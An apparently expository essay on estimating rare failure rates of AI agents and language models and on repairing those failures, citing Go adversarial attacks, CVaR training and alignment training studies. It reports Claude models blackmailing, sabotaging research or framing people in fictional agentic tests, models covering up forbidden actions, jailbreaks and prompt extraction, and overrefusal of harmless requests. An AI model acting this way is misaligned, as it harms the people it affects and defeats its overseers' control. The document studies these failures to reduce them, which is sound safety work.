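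Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard, the agent fails in 1% of hard situations, and it never fails elsewhere. The failure rate is one in 100,000, so random testing needs about ten million runs for a 10% standard error. If the tester instead draws half the runs from hard situations and half from the rest, each hard situation has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 20,000 runs, the agent faces 10,000 hard situations and fails in about 100 of them. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, which is one in 100,000, and its standard error is again about 10%.

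If there is also a kind of situation that the tester does not know about, and it occurs once in 100,000 runs and is always fatal, the true failure rate doubles to two in 100,000. The 10,000 runs outside the hard situations will include the fatal kind 0.1 times on average, so the chance that they never include it is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The estimate is still correct on average over repeated tests, but in that 90% of cases the tester will report a rate of about one in 100,000 with a 10% standard error, and will have no sign in the data that the true rate is twice as high. In most of the remaining cases, a single fatal run with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to 11 in 100,000, more than five times the true rate.

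With this proposal, reaching a 10% standard error would now take about five million runs, as many as with random testing. If the tester knew about both kinds of situation, the square-root rule would assign ten runs to hard situations for every run it assigned to fatal ones, and about 2,900 runs would be enough.

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor in place of f(x), which they did not know. They drew situations at random, kept each with probability √f(x), ran the agent only in those they kept, and reweighted the results. Getting an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 750 runs for simulated driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 runs for the simulated humanoid, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an accurate estimate must include every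 kind of failure that contributes much to the rate.

The same estimates helped choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid agent that random testing could not rank. The version chosen using these estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The accuracy of these estimates is good evidence that the predictor had not overlooked any important kind of failure. But Uesato and colleagues could check the estimates only because they had also measured the true failure rates, with five million random runs in driving and 20 million on the humanoid. A tester who needs importance sampling usually cannot measure the true rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside importance sampling and using the estimate from the random tests if they produce at least several failures. For the humanoid, their predictor also gave higher failure probabilities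 to situations unlike those in its training data.

Another precaution is a defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a fixed share λ of runs from the ordinary mix of situations, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this limit to obtain guarantees that hold after a finite number of runs. But even with limited weights, the tester can still miss an unknown kind of situation. In the worked example, no weight exceeded 2, and the tester still missed the fatal kind nine times in ten.

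A tester can also learn the proposal from failures as they occur. Kim and colleagues did this with school maths problems whose names and numbers could vary. The failures were highly concentrated. In one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. They began with all values equally likely and then, over several rounds, raised the probability of those that appeared in failures. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, random testing needed 156 times as many runs as this method to reach the same precision. The method also distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9% but whose failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4. However, it needs some failures to start from, and they left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few. The rates they measured were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, well above the one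 in 100,000 that "five nines" implies.

Importance sampling is harder when the tester changes many steps of a run instead of only its start. The weight is the product of one probability ratio per step, so small distortions compound. If the ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10% at each step, 10,000 runs of 200 steps are roughly as informative as 1,350 unweighted runs, and 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps are less informative than a single unweighted run.

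Language models also produce text in long sequences of steps. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while penalizing it for straying too far from the original. They adjust the penalty during training according to how unstable the weights have become. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known rates, some as low as one in a billion, in two small models. For one family of events with rates below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the computation used for training. Individual estimates were still rough. For events this rare in the smaller model, using 128 samples per estimate after training, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

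In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample extreme texts without training a copy of the model. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result in a way that favours extreme texts. They do this with several strengths of preference and pool the samples, which helps cover the range between ordinary and extreme texts. Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known rates below about one in 100,000 and found none. They attribute this to the difficulty of reaching isolated kinds of text through local edits.

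### Splitting a rare failure into more common steps

Splitting avoids such weights by dividing the path to a failure into levels. For the invented warehouse robot, the levels might be coming within two metres of a person, one metre, half a metre and ten centimetres, and then contact. The probability of contact is the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second from there, and so on. If each of the five probabilities is 1/10, the probability of contact is 1 in 100,000.

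The tester first runs the simulation many times and saves its state whenever the robot comes within two metres of someone. New runs start from copies of the saved states, with new random events, and the tester counts how many reach the next level. With n runs per level, the relative variance of each estimated probability is 0.9/(0.1 · n), or 9/n. The five variances add up to about 45/n, so a 10% relative standard error takes 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in all. This calculation assumes independent runs, but copies of the same earlier run are not fully independent.

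*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the gain depends strongly on where the tester places the levels. Distance is a poor measure if many collisions happen when somebody steps out from behind a shelf. The robot then goes from a harmless state to contact almost at once, so copying runs in which it was already near somebody does not help.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to text that a model has partly written. Each of N partial texts starts with a weight of 1/N. At regular checkpoints, the method groups the texts by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies texts in sparsely filled groups and removes some from crowded ones, so that each group has about the same number, without changing any group's total weight.

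For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 partial stories look harmless and 10 look as if they may turn toxic. Resampling produces 500 of each, giving each harmless-looking story a weight of 0.99/500 and each suspicious one a weight of 0.01/500. The model then continues all 1,000 as it normally would. The estimated rate of toxic stories is the total weight of those that turn out toxic. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, because resampling never changes the expected weight of any text.

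Poor grouping can still make the method worse than random sampling. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Liu and colleagues needed about half as many samples as random sampling for the same precision when they grouped texts by the model's internal activity early on and by a toxicity score later. When they used the toxicity score alone, they needed more than twice as many samples as random sampling, probably because early text seldom shows whether a story will become toxic. With random groups, they needed more than five times as many as random sampling.

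Even with the best grouping and 14,336 samples per estimate, the standard deviation across repetitions was about one and a half times the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain by more than a quarter, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million.

Splitting has an advantage when the definition of failure may change. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about seven times as common. Splitting estimates from the same samples remained within about 15% of the reference rate. Estimates from two methods that had learned to produce the original event were about 60% too low, because those methods seldom produced the texts that the wider definition added.

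### Extrapolating from the highest risks

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that have not yet occurred by studying the queries that came closest to causing one. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, for some behaviours, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A query that produced no harmful answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000.

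The forecast estimates Q(n), the elicitation probability that only the most dangerous one in n queries reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries can estimate Q(1,000), but a developer who expects a million queries needs Q(1,000,000). Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability P into a score, ψ = −log(−log P). Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, suggests that at high scores, the log of the share of queries scoring above ψ often follows a straight line, a · ψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and set the share to 1/n, which gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a.

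In practice, −log P shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −log P falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If this trend continues, the probability reaches 0.56% for one query in 10,000, 2.1% for one in 100,000 and 5.4% for one in a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all their combinations of test size and deployment size. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72%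 of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once, which can be high even if no single query is very likely to produce one.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as real queries, and attackers who adapt to the model will break that assumption. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six.

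Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analyse why such forecasts go wrong. They divide the error into parts:

- Fitting a line to the few highest scores and extending it tends to give too high a forecast. This effect depends on the number of scores and the length of the extrapolation, and hardly at all on the model. It occurs at nearly all realistic settings, including those Jones and colleagues used.
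- The true curve may bend. If very high scores become rare faster than the line implies, the forecast rises further above the truth. If they become rare more slowly, the bend offsets some or all of the overestimate.
- The test may lack a rare kind of case that is much riskier than the rest. The line then describes only the familiar cases, and the forecast can be far too low.

The method therefore usually predicts too much risk, but it can predict too little in the situation that worries developers most, when the test set contains none of the rare cases that cause failures. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an agent had to cross a small grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. A test set contained 0.15 trap layouts on average, so about 86% of test sets had none. The larger set that represented deployment contained about three on average and had at least one about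 95% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models so that their failures would be easier to forecast. The training penalized the gap between the forecast and the actual highest risks in a larger set of cases. Used alone, this penalty often made the models more predictable by making them fail more. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any update that would raise the risk of an individual case.

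In a second experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret when given a few prompts optimized to extract it. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold (roughly eightfold for the error itself), while ordinary training against leaks reduced it less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training made the worst leak about equally unlikely, but training for predictability changed the model's other behaviour far less. On the grid, the forecasts improved 14-fold and 15-fold under the two kinds of training. After a simple correction to the forecasts, the improvements were 52-fold for training for predictability and 26-fold for ordinary training.

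These results apply to a known danger, since the training data included the trap layouts and the optimized prompts. It is an open question whether such training would improve forecasts when the rare cases are missing from the training data too.

### Amplifying a suppressed failure

Safety training often makes a failure too rare to count, but the change it made to the model can be used to make the failure common again. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses this to estimate failure rates. Its main test case is the language model Qwen3-8B, trained to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality check, which can take slightly longer when more characters match, so an attacker can use the timing to guess the secret. The secure function takes the same time however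 many characters match.

The method first makes the failure more common. For each possible next word or symbol, it takes the log-probability from the model before safety training and adds α times the amount by which the training lowered it. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before safety training. Positive values go beyond undoing the training, so failures become more common than in either model.

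The second step is to choose α. Failures are still rare if α is too low, but if it is too high, nearly every answer fails and the failure rate no longer rises steadily with α. Reichherzer and colleagues find a value between these extremes by measuring how much the amplified model's outputs differ from those of the model before training, so nobody has to label outputs as failures. In the test case, they chose α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.

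The third step is to estimate the trained model's original failure rate. Over a suitable range, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly a straight line in α. Its slope equals the average, over the failed outputs, of how quickly each output's log-probability changes with α. This can be calculated from the word probabilities already computed, so one batch of outputs gives both a point on the line and its slope. Suppose the slope is 1.5 and the measured failure rate is 12%. The trained model's α is 5.5 lower than at the measured point, so its failure rate is 12% times e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. Errors in the slope matter more over longer distances. Here, if the true slope is 10% higher, the true rate is less than half the estimate.

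Reichherzer and colleagues estimated failure rates to within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 combinations of coding task and model version. They estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 using about 1,000 labelled outputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs at such rates.

They also applied importance sampling to the same batch as a check. Both methods worked well on short expressions, where a failure takes only one form. On longer functions, the amplified model sometimes failed in different ways from the trained one. In one such task, none of the failing programs found by direct counting appeared in the amplified batch. Importance sampling gave about 1% of the directly measured rate, while the extrapolated line was 31% too high. In another task, where the batch contained few of the relevant programs,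 the line gave about an eighth of the measured rate. When the batch contained nearly all of them, importance sampling was usually more accurate than the line.

Amplification suits a developer who wants to know whether safety training worked. It requires word probabilities from the model before and after that training, and the training must have affected the failure in question. The evidence so far comes from short coding tasks and one underlying model.

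### Scoring estimates of rare events

Researchers can compare these methods only on events whose true rates they know, and the result depends on how they score the errors. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's best estimate gives the best expected score. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) uses such a rule, in which the penalty for estimating a true rate r as e is r/e + ln(e/r) − 1. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, which is a problem because rare-event methods often return zero.

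Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a rule for scoring estimates that gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero and an adjustable extra penalty to underestimates. They used it to compare methods for estimating how often small language models would choose a particular word over random inputs. They measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, on more than four billion random inputs.

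Their own splitting method, which works on a network's internal activity, usually scored best when underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally. An older method, which treats parts of that activity as independent, generally gave estimates that were too high, and it scored best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

Importance sampling did badly because it often found no input that produced the rarest words, so it returned zero. Wu and Hilton had found it to be the better of the two approaches they tried. However, Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a tester would not know in practice. For a release decision, developers can use a method that tends to overestimate, or the less biased one with a wider safety margin. The second option lets anyone see how much caution went into the decision.

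### How much probability lies on unseen kinds

None of these methods reliably measures failures in kinds of situation that the tester has never produced. But the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, can show how often such situations will occur. It applies to situations as well as failures. If s kinds of situation appear exactly once among N random draws, the next draw will be of a new kind with probability about s/N.

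To see why, imagine removing one of the N observations at random. Its kind is missing from the remaining observations only if it appeared exactly once, which has probability s/N. The removed observation is like a new one arriving after N − 1 others, so s/N is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

For the car that faces a million rare kinds of trouble, about 9,900 kinds appear exactly once in ten million test miles. The estimate is therefore one new kind every 1,010 miles, which is correct. The tester can calculate this without knowing how many kinds there are.

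To turn this into a failure rate, the tester must also estimate how often the agent will fail in new situations. Suppose 40 kinds of situation each appeared once in a million random runs. About 4 in 100,000 future runs will then involve a new kind, which is 400 in ten million. If the agent fails in a tenth of those, that adds 40 failures. The one-tenth is a guess, because nobody has tested the agent in these situations.

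The result also depends on how finely the tester divides situations into kinds. If every run counts as its own kind, the estimate is always 100%, and if "rain" and "no rain" are the only kinds, it soon falls to zero. A useful division groups situations that the agent handles in the same way, but the tester may not know which situations those are. The observations must also come from the natural mix of situations. The 20,000 runs in the importance-sampling example would not qualify, because half came from hard situations.

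Good–Turing is much better at detecting many rare kinds of situation than a single one. When there are many, some will appear once by chance, which indicates that others remain unseen. The fatal situation in the earlier example was the only one of its sort. There is an 82% chance that 20,000 random runs would never include it, and if all the other kinds were common, the Good–Turing estimate would then be zero. By the rule of three, 20,000 runs without a given kind are compatible with it occurring as often as once in 6,700 runs.

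## Repairing a failure so that similar cases are covered

Suppose testers find that the warehouse robot sometimes hits people who step out from behind a shelf. Its developers could add a rule that limits its speed near the ends of shelves. They could retrain it on the recorded collisions, or on thousands of generated variations. They could change the training objective so that bad outcomes count for more in every situation. If the agent is a language model, they can try to teach it the reasons for the right behaviour. These options run roughly from narrow to broad. A narrow repair is usually quicker to make and easier to check, but the robot may still hit people who step out from behind a parked lorry.

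Breadth matters because a team can make only a limited number of repairs. In the example of the car that faces a million equally common kinds of trouble, assume that each repair covers c kinds at random, so some repairs overlap. After r repairs, the share of kinds left unrepaired is about e^(−rc/1,000,000). A team that wants to remove 90% of the kinds with 10,000 repairs therefore needs each repair to cover about 230 kinds.

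### Written rules

A written rule takes effect at once without changing the learned policy. Retraining can't erase it, and testers can check it separately from the rest of the agent. A shield is a component that replaces a policy's dangerous actions with safe ones.

A rule works only if the agent can tell when it applies. A rule to slow down at shelf ends won't slow a robot near a temporary stack of boxes that is missing from its map. Rules can also conflict. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might require incompatible actions in some situation. Rules therefore suit failures whose trigger is easy to sense and whose right response hardly varies. They are much less useful against failures such as deception by a language model, which can take too many forms to list.

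### Retraining on known failures

In adversarial training, developers look for situations that make the agent fail and then train it on them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well such repairs cover similar cases in the board game Go, where a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, played far better than any human. But earlier researchers had trained an attacking program that beat it in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring.

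Go should be an easy place to repair such a failure. The simulator is exact, the attacker can only make legal moves, and people can teach a beginner how to defend against the ring. Tseng and colleagues examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games from hand-written ring positions. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker.
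- They also trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view from small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The results depend on how much the defender searches before each move, measured in visits. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

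| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Positions from both of those attacks added, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
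| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% of the computation used to train the defender. The separately trained ring attack took less than 5%.

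After each of the nine rounds, the defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but it did not learn to defend against ring attacks in general. The new rings differed in size, position and the stones they enclosed, which makes little difference to a human defender. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program only meets opponents that play as it does.

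These results are strong evidence that a repair can cover far fewer similar cases than its designers expect. They are weaker evidence about accidents, because the attackers adapted to each repair, while people stepping out from behind shelves aren't looking for weaknesses that the last update left. An attacker can use a single weakness to win most games, but a robot with the same weakness might encounter it once in ten years. The Go results apply more directly to developers who expect deliberate attacks, as most developers of language models must.

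Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but this would require faster ways of finding varied attacks.

### Varied and harder training situations

Domain randomisation covers more situations without requiring developers to find each failure first. They randomly vary features of the simulator during training, which for the warehouse robot might include the lighting, the grip of the floor, the height of the shelves and the speed at which people walk. A policy that works across all these variations is more likely to work in a real warehouse that matches none of them exactly. Uesato and colleagues used a simple, hand-picked version of this when they trained their driving agent on sharper turns.

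Language-model developers can vary the context of a request in a similar way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from training conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. They added descriptions of software tools and used more varied system prompts, but left the user's request unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, mixing these conversations with the originals made the model improve somewhat faster on tests in which it acts as an agent.

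Randomisation covers only what the designers thought to vary, and it uses many runs on situations that the agent already handles. Environment design automatically selects training situations in which the agent does badly. But selecting only for poor results soon leads to impossible situations, such as a person stepping out ten centimetres in front of a robot moving at full speed. Many methods therefore select for regret, which is the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's own. If the robot succeeds 30% of the time in a situation where the best possible policy would succeed 35% of the time, the regret is only 5 points. A situation where it succeeds 60% of the time and 95% is possible has a regret of 35 points, so it is the better one to practise.

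Nobody knows the best possible result in a realistic task, so it has to be estimated. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, do this in a method called RARE, which restarts training from states where safety checks went badly:

1. While the agent trains, RARE saves states that the agent has seldom visited or in which its prediction of future reward was far off.
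2. At regular intervals, RARE thins out the saved states so that they differ from one another. It then runs the current policy many times from each one to measure how well it does.
3. It estimates the regret as the best result measured so far in or near that state, minus the current result. If there is no earlier measurement nearby, it assumes that a perfect result is possible.
4. In the next stage of training, it starts more episodes from states with high regret, or learns more often from episodes that began there.

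Gros and colleagues tested RARE on small grid worlds. In one, a car had to reach a finish line without hitting a wall, and its attempts to accelerate sometimes failed at random. On an example map, a car trained with a standard learning method reached the line with probability 0.50, compared with 0.65 for a method that restarts from rarely visited states and 0.74 for RARE. RARE was also better on two harder maps but not on a simpler one.

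To isolate the effect of using regret, Gros and colleagues also built a map with a narrow passage in which even the best policy would often crash. A version of RARE that restarted where results were worst spent too much of its training in the passage and did worse overall than the version that used regret.

This is good evidence that checking an agent during training and restarting from its weak points can repair them. It isn't evidence that the repairs transfer to other maps, because Gros and colleagues tested each agent on the map it had trained on. Their averages also leave out agents that never reached the goal. And failing a quarter of the time is far more frequent than the rare failures that matter in deployment, where even finding a state with high regret would take a search.

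### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small everyday saving can outweigh a rare disaster. Developers can instead minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss in the worst share α of runs. Let L be the loss in a run, and let q be the threshold that separates the worst share α from the rest. Then

CVaR = q + E[max(L − q, 0)]/α

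where E stands for the average over all runs. Suppose policy A loses 1 in 99% of runs and 100 in the other 1%, while policy B always loses 3. The average loss is 1.99 for A and 3 for B, so ordinary training prefers A. With α set to 1%, the CVaR is 100 for A and 3 for B, so CVaR training prefers B.

The usual way to train for this is a policy gradient. The agent completes N runs, and for each run i the algorithm calculates gᵢ, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that run more likely. The estimated gradient of the CVaR is

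(1/(αN)) · Σ (Lᵢ − q) · gᵢ

where the sum includes only runs with a loss above q. The algorithm then changes the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes the worst runs less likely.

With α at 1% and 1,000 runs, the algorithm uses at most ten runs for the estimate and discards the rest. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) puts the loss of efficiency at a factor of 1/α, which is 100 here. With so few runs, chance features of each one also affect the update. For example, if one of the ten crashes happened to follow a left turn, the agent may learn to avoid left turns.

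Heavy-tailed losses make this worse. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with shape 1.2, their variance is infinite, and a single loss can exceed all the others combined.

The algorithm also learns nothing from success, because it learns only from the worst 1% of runs. If the robot finds a clever way to avoid a person in one run, that run turns out well and is left out. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls this problem "blindness to success", a name it attributes to Greenberg and colleagues.

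The gradient can even vanish completely. As *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) explains, if all of the worst runs have the same result, then Lᵢ − q is zero for each of them. This matters a great deal for failures that an agent either has or doesn't have. Let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with failure rate p:

- If p is above α, every run in the worst share is a failure. The CVaR is 1 whatever the agent does, so the gradient is zero.
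- If p is below α, the CVaR is p/α. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing the ordinary failure rate. If p is one in 10,000, about 90% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no failure, and the estimated gradient is again zero.

CVaR therefore helps with rare, large losses but does little about rare situations. It is useful if some failures are much worse than others, or if the developers have a graded measure of severity, such as the speed of impact. It does not help an agent learn from failures that never occur in training.

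Several methods make CVaR training more efficient. Greenberg and colleagues start with α near 1, which is almost ordinary training, and lower it gradually. They also sample risky situations more often, and prove that sampling directly from the worst share would recover the lost factor of 1/α. A good failure predictor could supply such situations. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps the successful runs but limits how much credit they receive, so the agent can still learn from them without trying to keep improving in easy situations.

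### Teaching the reasons

A language model can also learn from explanations. Kutasov and colleagues tried this after Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In their tests, Claude was an agent that could advance its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of runs on average.

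Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. Claude behaved well in every example, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with added instructions that encouraged Claude to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers described the same actions but explained them more fully. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

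In another set of training data, Claude advised a user who faced a dilemma: the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. These conversations involved no tools and no threat to Claude, so they looked quite unlike the tests. Yet 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests.

The larger difference appeared in a separate automated audit that covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the look-alikes did not improve the results of held-out audits, while the model trained on advice did best in the overall category for misbehaviour. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on look-alike scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained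 on them. (These two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as whether the training situations were familiar or unfamiliar, and both kinds of situation worked well on the test only when the answers were good. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

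Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on generated documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

The researchers attribute the misbehavior to earlier safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When Claude 4 models acted as agents with tools, they fell back on patterns from general text, including fiction in which AI systems turn on people. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Training on the documents and stories changes those patterns, which may be why it helps in situations that no example covered.

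Other research at Anthropic found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on documents describing different principles. Many general lessons fit the same set of corrected failures, so the corrections alone do not determine which lesson an agent learns.

### How far repairs carry

There is good evidence both that broad training transfers and that repairs stay local, some of it from the same experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each kind, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean, across these benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement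 it achieved, so it scored zero if any benchmark did not improve.

For each of the ten kinds of failure, the best methods improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended audits with Petri, where the auditor invented new scenarios, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. The audits are the more convincing test, because some of the unseen benchmarks were closely related to the ones used in the search, such as different games from the same collection.

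When the agents worked on only one benchmark, almost none of the improvement transferred to other benchmarks for the same failure. For hidden instructions, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the benchmark it was selected on, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, so it made the model slightly worse on one of them. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. On average, the winning methods achieved almost no improvement on the benchmarks they had not been selected on.

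Whether a repair also fixes similar cases probably depends heavily on how the developers chose it. Many changes will fix a single set of cases, but most of them rely on something peculiar to that set. A change that fixes several different sets is much rarer and more likely to address the common cause. Developers who find one failure should therefore collect several dissimilar versions of it before repairing it.

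Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, and in that time models had aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents don't contradict the earlier measurements, since a method can reduce misbehaviour across many tests and still leave gaps. But they show that good results on tests designed to differ from the training data don't establish that a repair holds everywhere.

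An experiment could distinguish between the two views more directly. Before making any repair, researchers would define, say, 40 kinds of related failure and rank them by how different they are. For the robot, these might include a person behind another shelf, a child behind a curtain and a forklift reversing out of a lorry. They would repair 2 kinds, then 5, 10 and 20, using the same total amount of training data each time, and measure the failure rate on the kinds left out. As the number of repaired kinds grows, that rate will hardly change if repairs are local, but will fall if broad training transfers, even for the most distant kinds.

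An experiment with a language model would also vary whether the examples explain why the action is right. Kutasov and colleagues changed the situation and the quality of the answers in separate experiments, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the better audit results. A full comparison would require training four models on equal amounts of data, one for each combination of familiar or unfamiliar situations and answers with or without good reasons, and running the same audit on all four.

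Searching the repaired agent again would provide further evidence. If the search finds slight variations of the old failure, the repair was local, but if it finds only unrelated failures, the agent probably learned something general about the old one. By this standard, the repairs in Go were mostly local, because most of the new attacks that worked reliably were rings again.

Current evidence suggests that training on varied cases and good reasons transfers further than training on near-copies of a failure, but nobody has shown that it transfers to the rarest situations. Almost all measurements are of failures common enough to count in a few hundred runs. A repair that reduces misbehaviour from 22% to 1% in a test might reduce a one-in-a-million failure by the same proportion, or not at all.

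### Lost performance and returning failures

A repair can cause failures in situations it was never meant to change. Suppose a repair removes a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs but causes an equally harmful failure once in 50,000 ordinary runs. The agent is then twice as dangerous as before. Testers could easily miss the new failure, because by the rule of three they would need about 150,000 clean runs to show that it occurs less than once in 50,000.

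Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but scores on an instruction-following test still fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but if chance alone decided whether each score rose or fell, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The loss is probably real, although ten falls are less surprising than that figure suggests because all the comparisons use the same questions and some share the same original model.

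An agent can also appear safer because it does less. In the jailbreak experiments with a single benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had better safety scores than the methods that passed. On one benchmark, the rejected methods achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Developers therefore need to measure useful work as well as failures.

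Mixing fewer failing cases into the training data limits the damage to ordinary performance but weakens the repair. KataGo's developer kept the share of ring positions small. Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share in their nine rounds and accepted that the program might play worse in ordinary games.

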